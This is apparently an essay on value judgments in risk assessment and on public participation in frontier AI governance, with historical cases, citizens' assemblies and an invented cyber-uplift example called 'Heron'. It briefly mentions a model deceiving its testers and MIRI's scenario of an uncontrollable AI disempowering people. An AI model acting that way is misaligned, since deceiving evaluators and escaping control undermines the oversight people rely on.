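1. Nobody can assess a serious risk without making value choices.
2. Those choices belong to the people who have to live with the result.
3. People without specialist training can contribute competently.
4. They can do it fast enough, and without spreading details that would help an attacker.

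### Value choices inside the science

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists make value judgments within science itself. Defenders of value-free science have long granted that scientists use values to choose a subject, but they reply that this choice comes before the science begins. Rudner's argument concerns a later choice, whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, everyone would demand more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of faults.

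A little algebra, which is not in his paper, shows how much more. Let *p* be the probability that a hypothesis is true, *A* the harm of accepting it if it is false, and *B* the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting carries the smaller expected harm when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pB*, that is, when

$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

If shipping a faulty batch of buckles is 4 times as bad as scrapping a good one, the manufacturer should ship once the probability that the batch is safe exceeds 0.8. If selling a lethal drug is 999 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the probability that the drug is safe must exceed 0.999. Evidence that makes each product 95% likely to be safe is therefore enough for the buckles but not for the drug. No experiment can determine how much worse one error is than the other.

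Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in any inference that goes beyond what the evidence strictly proves. Heather Douglas argued in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, and in later work, that scientists ought to weigh the harm a mistake would do, because people act on what scientists tell them. Her best-known case is dioxin, an industrial pollutant. If scientists wrongly call it highly carcinogenic, regulators may shut down useful businesses, but if they wrongly clear it, people go on breathing and eating it. To reach a conclusion, scientists have to interpret ambiguous data and choose between a model with a safe dose and one in which even the smallest exposure does harm.

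The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do about them. Rudner had anticipated this objection. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and might be wrong about that too.

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, gave Jeffrey's side a better argument. Scientists can hedge without stating a probability. They can report a range, call an outcome possible, or state what follows from a certain assumption. By weakening a claim far enough, they can make it as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic. Betz's model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its report writers. It distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a process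 that scientists hardly understand to a quantity with a full probability distribution, and advises what kind of statement fits each. Douglas had objected that scientists still have to judge whether their account of the uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz replied that this judgment is seriously risky for some hedged claims but not for all of them. He seems to be right, since a claim like "We do not know how likely this is" is fairly safe.

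It is also not very useful, and on this point his critics have the stronger argument. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, observe that every hedge makes a claim more reliable but less informative. Analysts who run several models must still choose which ones and how many, which data count as evidence, and when to stop, and no formal method settles all of these trade-offs. Hicks and colleagues would also warn against taking the formula above too literally, since filling in *p* is an uncertain inference, and putting lives and money on one scale requires simplifying assumptions.

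Philosophers still disagree about whether scientists must make value judgments. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, contends that even the IPCC has to translate its claims for its readers. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but makes a new case for his conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise governments. On the other side, Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, doubts that the argument works against an ideally rational scientist, and Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers a new defence of Jeffrey.

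Betz recommends hedged reports, and METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring cheating, are almost exactly that. The IPCC sends its hedged findings to governments, which decide what to do. A frontier AI developer's assessors send theirs to their employer, which has to release the model or hold it back, and by then somebody must accept or reject the unhedged claim that the model "falls short of CB-2". Betz's method would therefore move the value choice from the assessors to the company's executives.

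Anthropic openly made a value choice when it treated its recent models as past the CB-1 threshold without being sure that they were. The choice was sensible and follows Rudner's reasoning about the drug, but the test results did not require it. The first premise therefore holds for verdicts on whether a model is safe enough, even if Betz is right about many of the measurements behind them.

Jasanoff (2020) reaches the same premise by a different argument. In *No Funeral Bells*, written with Hilton Simmet, she argues that values enter public facts in at least four ways, beginning with the choice of which realities matter for politics. A scientist could follow Betz's advice fully and still answer a question that someone else chose.

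### Whose values?

Betz defends value-free science on the grounds that institutions with a democratic mandate, not a handful of experts, should set collective goals. His opponents mostly agree with this premise, so they have to explain where the values should come from if scientists can't avoid using some.

Elected representatives, and the regulators who answer to them, are the obvious source of values for scientists to use. Hicks and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Schroeder, in which scientists would rely on values that elected officials have endorsed, or on the mandate in a statute, such as an environmental agency's duty to protect human health. This is a serious rival to public participation, because voters can remove representatives but not a citizens' panel, and the people with time to sit on a panel may not resemble everybody else.

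However, mandates don't settle every choice an analyst has to make. An analyst with a duty to protect human health must still decide whether to demand 95% or 99.9% confidence, and no parliament could vote on every choice of that sort. Mandates are even less specific in frontier AI. California and the European Union impose duties on developers, but Anthropic wrote the definition of CB-2 and then judged its own model against it. The argument for leaving such decisions to elected representatives would be a good one if they were setting these thresholds, but that reform hasn't happened yet either.

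Citizens can also advise the people they elect. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay on history's lessons for governing AI, describes how this worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the mid-1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different organisms, and some feared this could make harmless microbes dangerous. They called a voluntary halt, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, and drafted safety rules that became the basis of federal guidelines in June 1976. On the evening those guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing. A new local review board then met twice a week through the autumn to hear scientists explain their plans and to hold debates on rival safety rules. The city threatened to ban the research if the board could not agree on rules the council would accept. The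 elected council passed an ordinance on the research in February 1977.

The second premise holds in that weaker form, in which citizens shape a decision that somebody accountable makes. But this does not help, for example, people in Nairobi who use an American model or suffer from its misuse, because they have no vote in California and no seat on a Californian panel.

There is less evidence that citizens can help with the technical judgements. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by the US National Research Council, recommended combining expert analysis with public deliberation, but Douglas found that it never discussed how much evidence is enough. Brian MacGillivray, whose defence of value-free risk assessment prompted the reply by Hicks and colleagues, says that public deliberation exercises have mostly dealt with framing. His critics concede that more work is needed, but they cite a case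 in which Douglas thinks participants handled inductive risk successfully.

### Sheep, caesium and lay knowledge

The standard evidence that lay people can contribute comes from the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain in early May 1986 brought down radioactive caesium from the burning reactor at Chernobyl. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers there and described what happened in *Misunderstood Misunderstandings* (1992) and other writings.

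Ministers at first played down any danger. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of local sheep for three weeks, because its scientists expected caesium levels in the lambs to fall quickly. When they did not, the government extended the ban indefinitely. Some British farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The forecast relied on what scientists knew about clay soils, where minerals bind caesium and keep it from plant roots. Hill soils in Cumbria are acid and peaty, so the caesium stays mobile. Grass takes it up, sheep eat the grass, and their droppings return it to the ground.

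The farmers knew how hill farming works, though they were not experts on caesium. When officials suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys, farmers could see that there was too little of it and that grazing it bare would hurt them later in the year. Scientists fenced sheep into plots treated with bentonite, a clay that binds caesium. Farmers warned that sheep used to the open fell do badly in pens, which would spoil the comparison, and the scientists eventually abandoned the trial. Many farmers also suspected the nearby nuclear site at Sellafield, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials insisted that the caesium came from Chernobyl, but later had to accept that a good part of it was older.

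Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, thought people were drawing the wrong lesson from this. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they argued that the farmers were experts without certificates, and that "lay expertise" is a contradiction in terms. They distinguished contributory expertise, enough skill to add to the work of a field, from interactional expertise, enough command of its language to talk usefully with those who do the work. The farmers, unlike a Cumbrian shopkeeper, had contributory expertise in hill sheep. Collins and Evans would therefore invite people like the farmers into the technical discussion and leave the general public its ordinary political rights. They feared that unless someone drew a line, there would be no principled point at which to stop adding people to a technical decision.

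Jasanoff replied in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) that courts, agencies and other institutions settle who counts as an expert on a particular question, so expertise is not a natural property for sociologists to detect. She added that the public has reasons to take part besides supplying knowledge, such as holding experts to account and challenging how they frame an issue. In his own reply, *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003), Wynne accused Collins and Evans of assuming that everyone already agrees on what the question is. Officials in Cumbria thought the question was how much caesium the lambs contained. The farmers were also asking whether they could go on farming, and whether to believe a government that had been secretive about Sellafield.

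Collins and Evans seem right that the case shows people with long practical experience can catch mistakes that scientists miss. Nothing in it suggests that a random group of citizens would have warned anyone about the pens. But Jasanoff and Wynne are right that catching mistakes isn't the only job. A country also has to decide how much contamination to accept in return for keeping its hill farms alive, and neither a farmer's knowledge of sheep nor a scientist's knowledge of caesium can settle that.

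The same division applies to frontier AI, though neither side wrote about it. On some questions, people are in the farmers' position. A nurse who uses a model on night shifts knows how tired staff treat its advice, and a programmer who supervises agents all day knows which warnings people click away. The public has little to add on whether a model can help design a fungus that destroys crops. But specialists have no special authority on how sure a developer should be before it releases such a model, although people need to understand the evidence to answer sensibly.

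The Cambridge board suggests that members of the public can learn enough. According to an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the board's members did not discover any new biological hazard. Residents asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. The essay also credits the ordinance with building trust and helping the city become a centre of biotechnology. That is harder to accept on this evidence, since a city with both Harvard and MIT had a fair chance of becoming one anyway.

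### Speed and secrecy

Cambridge took about eight months to get from its first hearing to its ordinance. In a similar span, from February to late September 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Opus 5, the two 5.1 models and Opus 5.5, which came three weeks after the 5.1 models. A citizens' panel that tried to judge each model would still be learning the basic terms when the next one was released.

The Cambridge board wrote rules for laboratories rather than judging each experiment, and the rules stayed in force while the science moved on. Citizens could do the same for frontier AI by working on questions that change more slowly than the models do: how much confidence a developer needs before it declares a model below a threshold, who has to check, and what must happen when the evidence is unclear. CB-1 and CB-2 have already outlasted several models. The biologists had also voluntarily stopped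 the riskiest experiments before the city took up the question, which gave everyone time. If a model is already on the market, a panel has to work on the rules for later ones, and it would be no use in an emergency.

Secrecy is the harder problem, because a full public account of how a model helps with biological weapons could help someone make them. Developers and governments have good reason to withhold such material, and the essay in Issues in Science and Technology accepts that some nuclear secrets also deserved protection.

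Its history of nuclear secrecy nevertheless gives two reasons for caution. First, secrecy gave away what it was meant to hide. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals agreed to hold papers back. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that fission papers were disappearing from an American journal, concluded that the military potential was real, and pressed Moscow to act. Second, secrecy later protected officials from criticism. After the war, the United States classified whole categories of nuclear information by default. Investigators accused scientists who favoured civilian control of communist sympathies, and officials often refused the scientists' lawyers the relevant documents on grounds of national security.

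Many of the decisions citizens would have to make do not depend on dangerous details. People can decide how sure a developer must be that a model won't help make a weapon without learning how to make one, much as the Cambridge board could set rules for containing microbes without learning to engineer them. Checking a particular model is different, because the developer may redact much of the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did when METR reviewed its research. A panel could set the standard of proof in advance, but someone with access to the unredacted evidence would have to judge whether it meets that standard.

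## Framing an AI risk assessment with the public

A citizen panel may set the standard of proof, but someone has usually decided before the panel meets what the developer has to prove. This framing also determines what counts as relevant evidence and as a possible answer.

### How the question shapes the evidence

In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used computing power to decide which AI models needed closer attention, with a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Officials applying a rule like this have to count operations, but they don't have to find out whether people have lost their jobs or whether a smaller model has deceived its testers, because neither fact would change how the rule applies. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, object that the order equated computing power with danger. One advantage of the threshold was that a developer could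 tell in advance whether a model would cross it.

The public can join a decision at different stages. Suppose a hospital is considering buying a model to answer patients' calls at night. If the managers ask patients whether it should sound formal or friendly, they are asking only for preferences. If they ask a panel whether the model is safe enough for night calls, the panel is answering a question someone else set. Patients help set the question only if they can say that the hospital should first find out why it has so few night nurses, and the managers then have to look into it.

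Patients' preferences are worth collecting because patients know better than managers which tone frightens them. But a hospital could collect thousands of these preferences without learning that most patients would rather have a nurse than an AI system.

There is little sign that developers involve the public in setting capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that Google DeepMind had asked members of the public what levels of risk they find acceptable. The reviewers gave the company partial credit (10%) on this criterion for drawing on research and industry forums.

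*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes affected members of the public among those who should help define acceptable risk. For the problem of how to trade off competing aims when deciding whether to deploy a model, it names developers' staff, decision theorists, ethicists and risk managers, but not the public. It seems the public should help with the second problem instead of the first, or at least with both, because people need less technical knowledge to weigh competing aims than to tie a risk criterion to a measurable harm.

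### One release under two frames

An invented case shows how much a risk assessment depends on the question asked. A company has trained a model called Heron, which is good at finding flaws in software. The company's staff first ask whether Heron gives attackers significant help, which they have defined in advance as doubling a novice's chance of breaking into a test network.

They recruit 80 novices and give Heron to half of them. Without it, 5 of 40 get in, or 12.5%. With it, 12 of 40 get in, or 30%, which is 2.4 times as many. Heron is over the threshold, so the company adds a classifier that blocks requests resembling attacks. In a new group of 40 with the protected version, 6 get in, or 15%. The ratio is now 1.2, and the company releases Heron.

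Now suppose the question had been: "On what terms, if any, should it be deployed?" The trial still matters, but the company also has to find out who would be on the receiving end. It learns that large banks repair a newly discovered flaw in about 4 days and small hospitals in about 60. If 2,000 novices a year attacked small hospitals, and the odds from the trial carried over (a large assumption), the expected number of extra break-ins would be

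$$2{,}000 \times (0.15 - 0.125) = 50$$

Nobody had a reason to do this calculation under the first question, because a ratio of 1.2 had already answered it. The flaws that Heron helps defenders repair might or might not justify fifty break-ins. People could also look for a way to avoid most of the break-ins, such as giving Heron to defenders 60 days before anyone else.

| | Does it give attackers significant help? | On what terms, if any, should it be deployed? |
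|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Success rates with and without Heron; tests of the classifier | The same, plus repair times, benefits to defenders, narrower alternatives, and who pays for a break-in |
| **Participants** | The company's testers and outside security experts | The same, plus hospital staff, patients, customers, insurers and officials |
| **Possible verdicts** | Below the threshold: release. Above it: add safeguards and test again. Unclear: test further, or assume it is above | Release to everyone; release to defenders first; release with a compensation fund; sell a narrower tool; wait; do not release |

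A small team can answer the narrow question quickly, outsiders can repeat the trial, and the company can compare Heron with its previous model. Without the trial, anyone answering the wide question would be guessing. The wide question also takes longer to answer and gives lobbyists more to try to influence, since every term of deployment costs somebody money.

Companies already set terms for deploying their AI models. Anthropic, for example, sent most of Opus 5.5's cybersecurity tasks to an older model, and the public had no part in that decision.

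### Rival accounts of the danger

People who agree to ask the wide question may still disagree about what the danger is. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three accounts of the danger, using one manifesto-like text for each. They draw on a concept from Jasanoff's later work, the sociotechnical imaginary, which she defines as a vision of a desirable future that people hold collectively, institutions stabilise, and people act out in public. This vision rests on a shared idea of the social order that science and technology could bring about.

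The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects that an AI more intelligent than people would pursue its own aims and disempower or kill them. MIRI wants international agreement on an "off switch" for development. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen fears stagnation instead. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he argues that everything good comes from growth and that regulators stand in its way. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with communities that technology has harmed, is concerned with present-day surveillance, exploited labour and inequality. Under its research philosophy, communities help formulate the problem and are paid for their work, and deciding not to build something is legitimate.

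The study does not apply these accounts to Heron, but they suggest that panels briefed by different groups would look for different evidence. A panel briefed by MIRI would ask whether Heron brings an uncontrollable system closer. One briefed by Andreessen would count the break-ins that Heron could have prevented during each month of delay. One briefed by DAIR would ask whether the hospitals wanted such a tool on the market at all. Each panel could work honestly and still produce findings that were of no use to the other two.

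Oldenburg and Papyshev also argue that all three accounts are deterministic, since each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This part of the argument is weak. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist, and MIRI's warning is conditional in the same way. Whether the warning is correct depends on how AI systems behave. Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that DAIR explicitly rejects determinism. They do not trace how any of these ideas reach officials.

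Oldenburg and Papyshev's better point is that an account can make some policies hard to consider. If every restraint on technology is an attack on progress, as Andreessen's manifesto implies, no regulation could count as a success. Official categories can have a similar effect. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties according to the type of system, so a system in a low-risk category may escape attention even if people use it in an unexpected and harmful way. Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer continuous monitoring and policies judged by observable results.

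That suits harms frequent enough for people to learn from, such as bad medical advice, but it suits MIRI's scenario much less, because people could observe the result only once it was too late. So their pragmatism also favours some accounts of risk over others, and a panel would need to hear that objection too.

### What happened to Britain's GM debate

The best-known attempt to ask a whole country a broad question about a technology is *GM Nation?*, a public debate held in Britain in 2003. The government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. On the advice of its own biotechnology commission, it funded the debate, and a board at arm's length from ministers ran it.

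The board began with nine workshops, most of them for ordinary members of the public, to find out how people themselves saw the issues. It used the results to prepare the questions and materials for the debate. More than 600 meetings followed in June and July, and organisers received about 37,000 feedback forms. Anybody could attend or fill in a form. As a check, the board recruited 77 people who were not already active on the subject. They met in small groups, spent two weeks looking into GM for themselves, and met again.

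On more than half the forms, people opposed GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. The 77 recruits started out less hostile but became more worried about the risks as they learned more. People in both groups distrusted the government and the companies, and asked who would profit and whether anyone needed the crops.

Tom Horlick-Jones and colleagues, who evaluated the debate independently in *A Deliberative Future?* (2004), found that the open meetings had mostly attracted people who were already engaged and opposed. People surveyed from the wider population were more ambivalent. The debate was also poorly timed, since it closed three months before the results came out in October from the government's years of field trials on how GM crops affected farmland wildlife.

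In March 2004 the government announced that there was no scientific case for a blanket ban and that it would judge each crop on its merits. It approved one type of maize subject to conditions, and promised to consult on compensation for farmers who lost money because of GM crops nearby. Bayer, the company behind the maize, withdrew it within weeks and blamed the conditions.

Participants had therefore helped to set the question for the debate, but ministers returned to the risks of each crop when they made their decision, which left little room for objections to corporate control of farming. The debate probably had some effect, since public hostility is likely to have made the conditions stricter and the market less attractive. But it is hard to separate its influence from that of supermarkets and campaigners, who had opposed GM food for years.

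### What people have been allowed to decide about AI

An early exercise in frontier AI started with a much narrower question. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes the aim as a public "constitution", a list of principles for an AI model. The organisers chose a sample that resembled the adult population. Participants voted online on one another's proposed rules and could add their own.

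About half the ideas in the constitution that resulted from this exercise, known as Collective Constitutional AI, matched those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. A small research model that Anthropic trained on the public version showed less social bias on a standard test than a comparison model and was about as good at language and mathematics. The exercise also had a modest effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it credited the exercise for a new principle on disability rights.

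This is a better record than most consultations have. Still, participants only gave their preferences on how a chatbot should behave. They had no say in how capable it should be or what evidence Anthropic would need before releasing it.

A Swiss assembly gave its members much more freedom. The AI centre at EPFL, a federal university of technology in Lausanne, held it with the University of Geneva over two weekends in November 2025 and shared the cost with a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who completed a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to give up four days, and the organisers drew 40 members from this group by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and political views.

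Only about one in 40 of the people invited could therefore be selected. Among these volunteers, 49.2% had a degree, compared with 44.0% of everyone who answered, and 6.8% placed themselves well to the right, compared with 11.2%. The weighted lottery reduced the share of graduates to 37.5% and raised the right-wing share to 8.1%. It could not correct for whatever makes people willing to spend two weekends on a public question, and the members were unusually regular voters.

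The participants spent the first day learning about AI. On the second day they proposed issues and sorted them into eight groups, which they reduced to five on the third: the role of the state, access and education, work, distinguishing human work from AI output, and responsible use. On the last day they drafted proposals and voted on them, with the text on a large screen so that they could check every change. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans.

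Loss of control, the issue that occupies most assessors of frontier AI, is not one of the five issues, although 63% of questionnaire respondents had been worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's preamble does ask for limits on AI making decisions by itself, and its proposals include a task force on cybercrime. The members may have underrated loss of control, or they may have preferred issues on which Switzerland could act. Either way, organisers who let the public set the question have to accept that the public may choose a different one from theirs.

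The proposals bind nobody. EPFL AI Center describes them as a working basis for academic, institutional and political reflection.

In four other exercises, the organisers chose the starting subject or list of proposals. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) covers a citizens' jury on healthcare, whose members believed that AI should always work alongside humans. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a Deliberative Poll, in which a sample of people answer the same questions before and after discussing a subject with balanced briefings. The poll was about Colorado's AI law, which applies to algorithms that make decisions about people and not to generative AI. The same laboratory ran Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, which was about systems that carry out tasks for a user. The European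 panel in The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* discussed AI as one of several topics.

| Exercise | Organiser | Participants | Subject or question | Result and intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish citizens' jury, September to December 2024 | IPPOSI, a platform for patient groups, science and industry | 24 people, representative of the population | The use of AI in healthcare | 25 recommendations, including strong legislation |
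| US Deliberative Poll, October 2025 | Stanford's laboratory | 202 people nationally and 52 from Colorado, with control groups | Proposals in Colorado's AI law | Informed opinions, to help shape regulation |
| Industry forum, November 2025 | Stanford's laboratory, with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash | A representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States | How people should use AI agents, and where users see most value | Feedback for the companies' products and policies |
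| European Citizens' Panel, 2026 | European Commission | About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states | Democratic resilience | 23 recommendations, which the Commission says will inform its work |

Of the six AI exercises, only the Swiss one clearly let participants choose the issues, though the issues had to concern AI. None had participants consider whether a company should release a particular frontier model, or on what terms.

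There may be a practical reason for that. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about participation in commercial AI laboratories, and nine of them worked in the industry. One interviewee recalled that a project in which members of the public discussed AI models in general lacked focus, and that the company saw no useful result. Interviewees found it easier to consult people about a product with a clear purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have. A question about Heron would avoid some of this difficulty, because participants could discuss particular hospitals and a particular delay.

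### A court instead of an assembly

Zeynep Pamuk, who criticised Jasanoff's account of the pandemic, proposes bringing citizens into disputes among experts through a revised form of what became known as the science court. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz suggested the original in 1967. In his version, scientists on each side of a dispute would argue their case and question their opponents. A panel of scientists from other fields would rule on the facts and leave questions of value to politicians.

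In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), Pamuk keeps the contest between experts but has a jury of citizens decide the outcome. She doubts that anyone can separate facts from values as neatly as Kantrowitz hoped. The two sides would argue about a policy that depends on contested science. Each would have a reason to expose the assumptions and gaps in the other's evidence, so jurors would not have to find them unaided.

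In Heron's case (again an inference), one team of security experts might argue that the classifier can withstand attacks, and another that skilled attackers would get past it within a week. The second team would point out that a difference of one person, between 5 break-ins and 6, is too small to show that the classifier has removed the danger. Citizens at an ordinary assembly might instead hear from a single expert who thought the trial was adequate.

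A contest needs sides, though, so a dispute with five reasonable positions may have to be reduced to two. A weak position also gains credibility when it gets half the time. With frontier AI, the company would hold most of the evidence, so its opponents could not properly test the case against release unless the court could order disclosure.

Somebody has to write the question that a science court's jury answers. If that question were "Does the classifier work?", the jury would return to the narrow frame however well the experts argued. The court would be most useful after a more open body, such as an assembly, had decided what was in dispute.

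### Why participation often changes little

Jasanoff's warning that participation alone is not enough applies to all these schemes. "What has to change is the culture of governance", she wrote in her 2003 paper. That means officials and companies have to get used to letting other people's views change what they do. Otherwise, they can hold a consultation and still go ahead as planned.

Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, argued in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful claim that they considered all sides while only some sides benefit. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues apply her criticism to AI in *Power to the People?* (2022), and warn that organisers who have already chosen an aim may use participants' voices to reach it.

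The simplest way for this to happen is through *timing*. The Collective Intelligence Project joined the industry forum on agents to get public input quickly. Yet its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* acknowledges that companies are already deploying agents, and that decisions about them are "de facto being made". Ireland has been slower still. Its parliamentary committee on AI recommended a citizens' assembly in its first interim report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee repeated the recommendation in its second report in June 2026, and its vice chair was still pressing the government to act (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

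A permanent assembly would at least spare governments from setting one up each time. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a British project recommended one. The recommendation came from an assembly of stakeholders.

Recruitment is a problem even for careful organisers, as the Swiss figures show, and many researchers are less careful. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. In 14 of them, researchers claimed to have representative samples, but use of the term was inconsistent across the papers. In 38 of the 44, researchers did not get feedback from participants while designing the survey. A representative sample would not have made up for that, because participants could still have been answering the wrong questions.

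Sponsors can also steer the outcome. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues remembered a company telling a team to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Most sponsors probably don't need to intervene so directly, because they usually write the questions. The two guiding questions at the forum on agents were where users see the most value in agents and how people should use them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* describes an effort to learn what an informed public would like AI technologies to do for them. Someone who thinks agents should never handle money could say so in answer to the question about how people should use them, but the discussion starts from the assumption that people will use agents.

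The Swiss organisers worked harder at neutrality, but it is hard to be sure they achieved it. The first expert to address the assembly came from EPFL's AI centre, which was also the host. The members later called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI. This does not prove that anyone steered them, since people often warm to a subject as they learn about it. But members who had been influenced without noticing could also have rated EPFL's neutrality highly.

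### Input that an institution can process

Organisers can also lose the most important objections when they write up what people told them. A small example comes from *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to give policymakers lay people's ideas about who should do what to prevent harm from AI in the media. The team began with a list of harms that earlier participants had rated for severity and other qualities. An expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten, including changes to job roles, with harms that policy seemed more likely to affect.

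Lay participants read a short story about each harm and suggested responses. Barnett and colleagues merged similar suggestions and removed those that were not policies, such as families helping relatives addicted to AI content. Other participants ranked what remained, and a language model turned the results into one-page fact sheets. The researchers explain each step openly, and most of the steps make sense if the reader is a busy official, but together they mean that the official never learns which worries were left out.

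Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, think something similar happens wherever public bodies have to document participation, and they call it the legibility trap. The idea comes from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify society into categories they can administer. An agency that has to prove it consulted people will record attendance, comments and concerns, and it sets these categories before anybody speaks. A person who thinks the agency should not have the system at all fits none of them, so the agency is least likely to record the objection that would restrict it most.

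Pandey and Saxena looked for this pattern in 22 documents from three American cases. The first is a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in 2016 to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings. Its process evaluation lists caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as outside stakeholders. None of the documents lists the families whose data went into the tool as participants. Separate research had recorded families' objection that the tool treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting, but the official documents do not show that the county considered this objection.

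Detroit police acquired facial recognition in 2017 without public input. Opponents testified at council hearings for years. In 2020 Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that a majority-Black city was using a racially biased technology that mostly white cities were banning. A councilman replied, in effect, that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. The city later passed a law that requires a hearing and a vote before police acquire new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

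Oakland, California, did better. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of an independent privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute this partial success to four conditions: a power to refuse that existed before any consultation, a review body outside the police, a burden of proof on the agency that wants the technology, and an annual review. Campaigners had won all four through political organising. Even so, a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents from the commission, whose nine volunteers had no full-time staff.

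The Allegheny case is strong evidence for the trap, because a reader can see who is missing. The Detroit case is weaker. The claim that the council turned Petty's testimony into a mere preference relies on a radio station's report of the meeting, not the council's own record. The council may also have understood her and disagreed. Pandey and Saxena tend to treat losing a vote like never having one's objection recorded, though the two are different. Their three cases, which they chose for their differences, cannot show how common the trap is.

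Their argument explains why more paperwork may not help. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from a committee of the World Internet Conference, grades public participation in tiers from S down to D. Risk education alone is enough for tier C, so a body could earn a passing grade for talking to the public without listening to it. The higher tiers require consultation, and tier S also requires responses to comments, but even tier S doesn't require giving anyone outside the power to refuse.

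No developer of frontier AI is in Oakland's position, and Pandey and Saxena studied public agencies rather than companies. Still, one proposal would give citizens something closer to real power over developers. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions for AI models, and a developer would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. Developers, research organisations and any group that collected 100,000 signatures could submit drafts.

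This would meet some of Oakland's conditions. The council would be a standing body outside the companies, and a developer that ignored it would lose money. However, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and the members would select constitutions rather than write them. Like the participants in Anthropic's 2023 exercise, the members would decide how models should behave, though with far more leverage. They still could not vote to delay a model like Heron until small hospitals had repaired their systems.

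## Who is exposed and who benefits

In the Heron example, small hospitals needed about 60 days to repair a software flaw and large banks needed about 4, so the same attack would do more damage at a hospital. Vulnerability is how susceptible people are to harm, and it covers differences like this one, including those with social causes. Distribution is how a technology's harms, benefits and decision-making power are divided among people. In Heron's case, it covers the company's income, the patients' losses, and the company's power to choose the release date.

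A remedy for vulnerability can leave the distribution of gains and losses unchanged, and vice versa. A grant that let hospitals repair security flaws in 4 days would make them much less vulnerable, but the company would still receive the income and make the decision. If the company instead compensated hospitals for break-ins, it would redistribute the losses, but the hospitals would be just as easy to break into.

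### Groups and the people in them

By 2003 risk analysts had begun to include social and economic factors when studying vulnerability. Jasanoff objected that they still analyzed populations rather than individuals, which hides differences within a group and reduces people to "statistical representations". A category such as "small hospitals" (not her example) would group a hospital that has a full-time security engineer with one that has no security staff.

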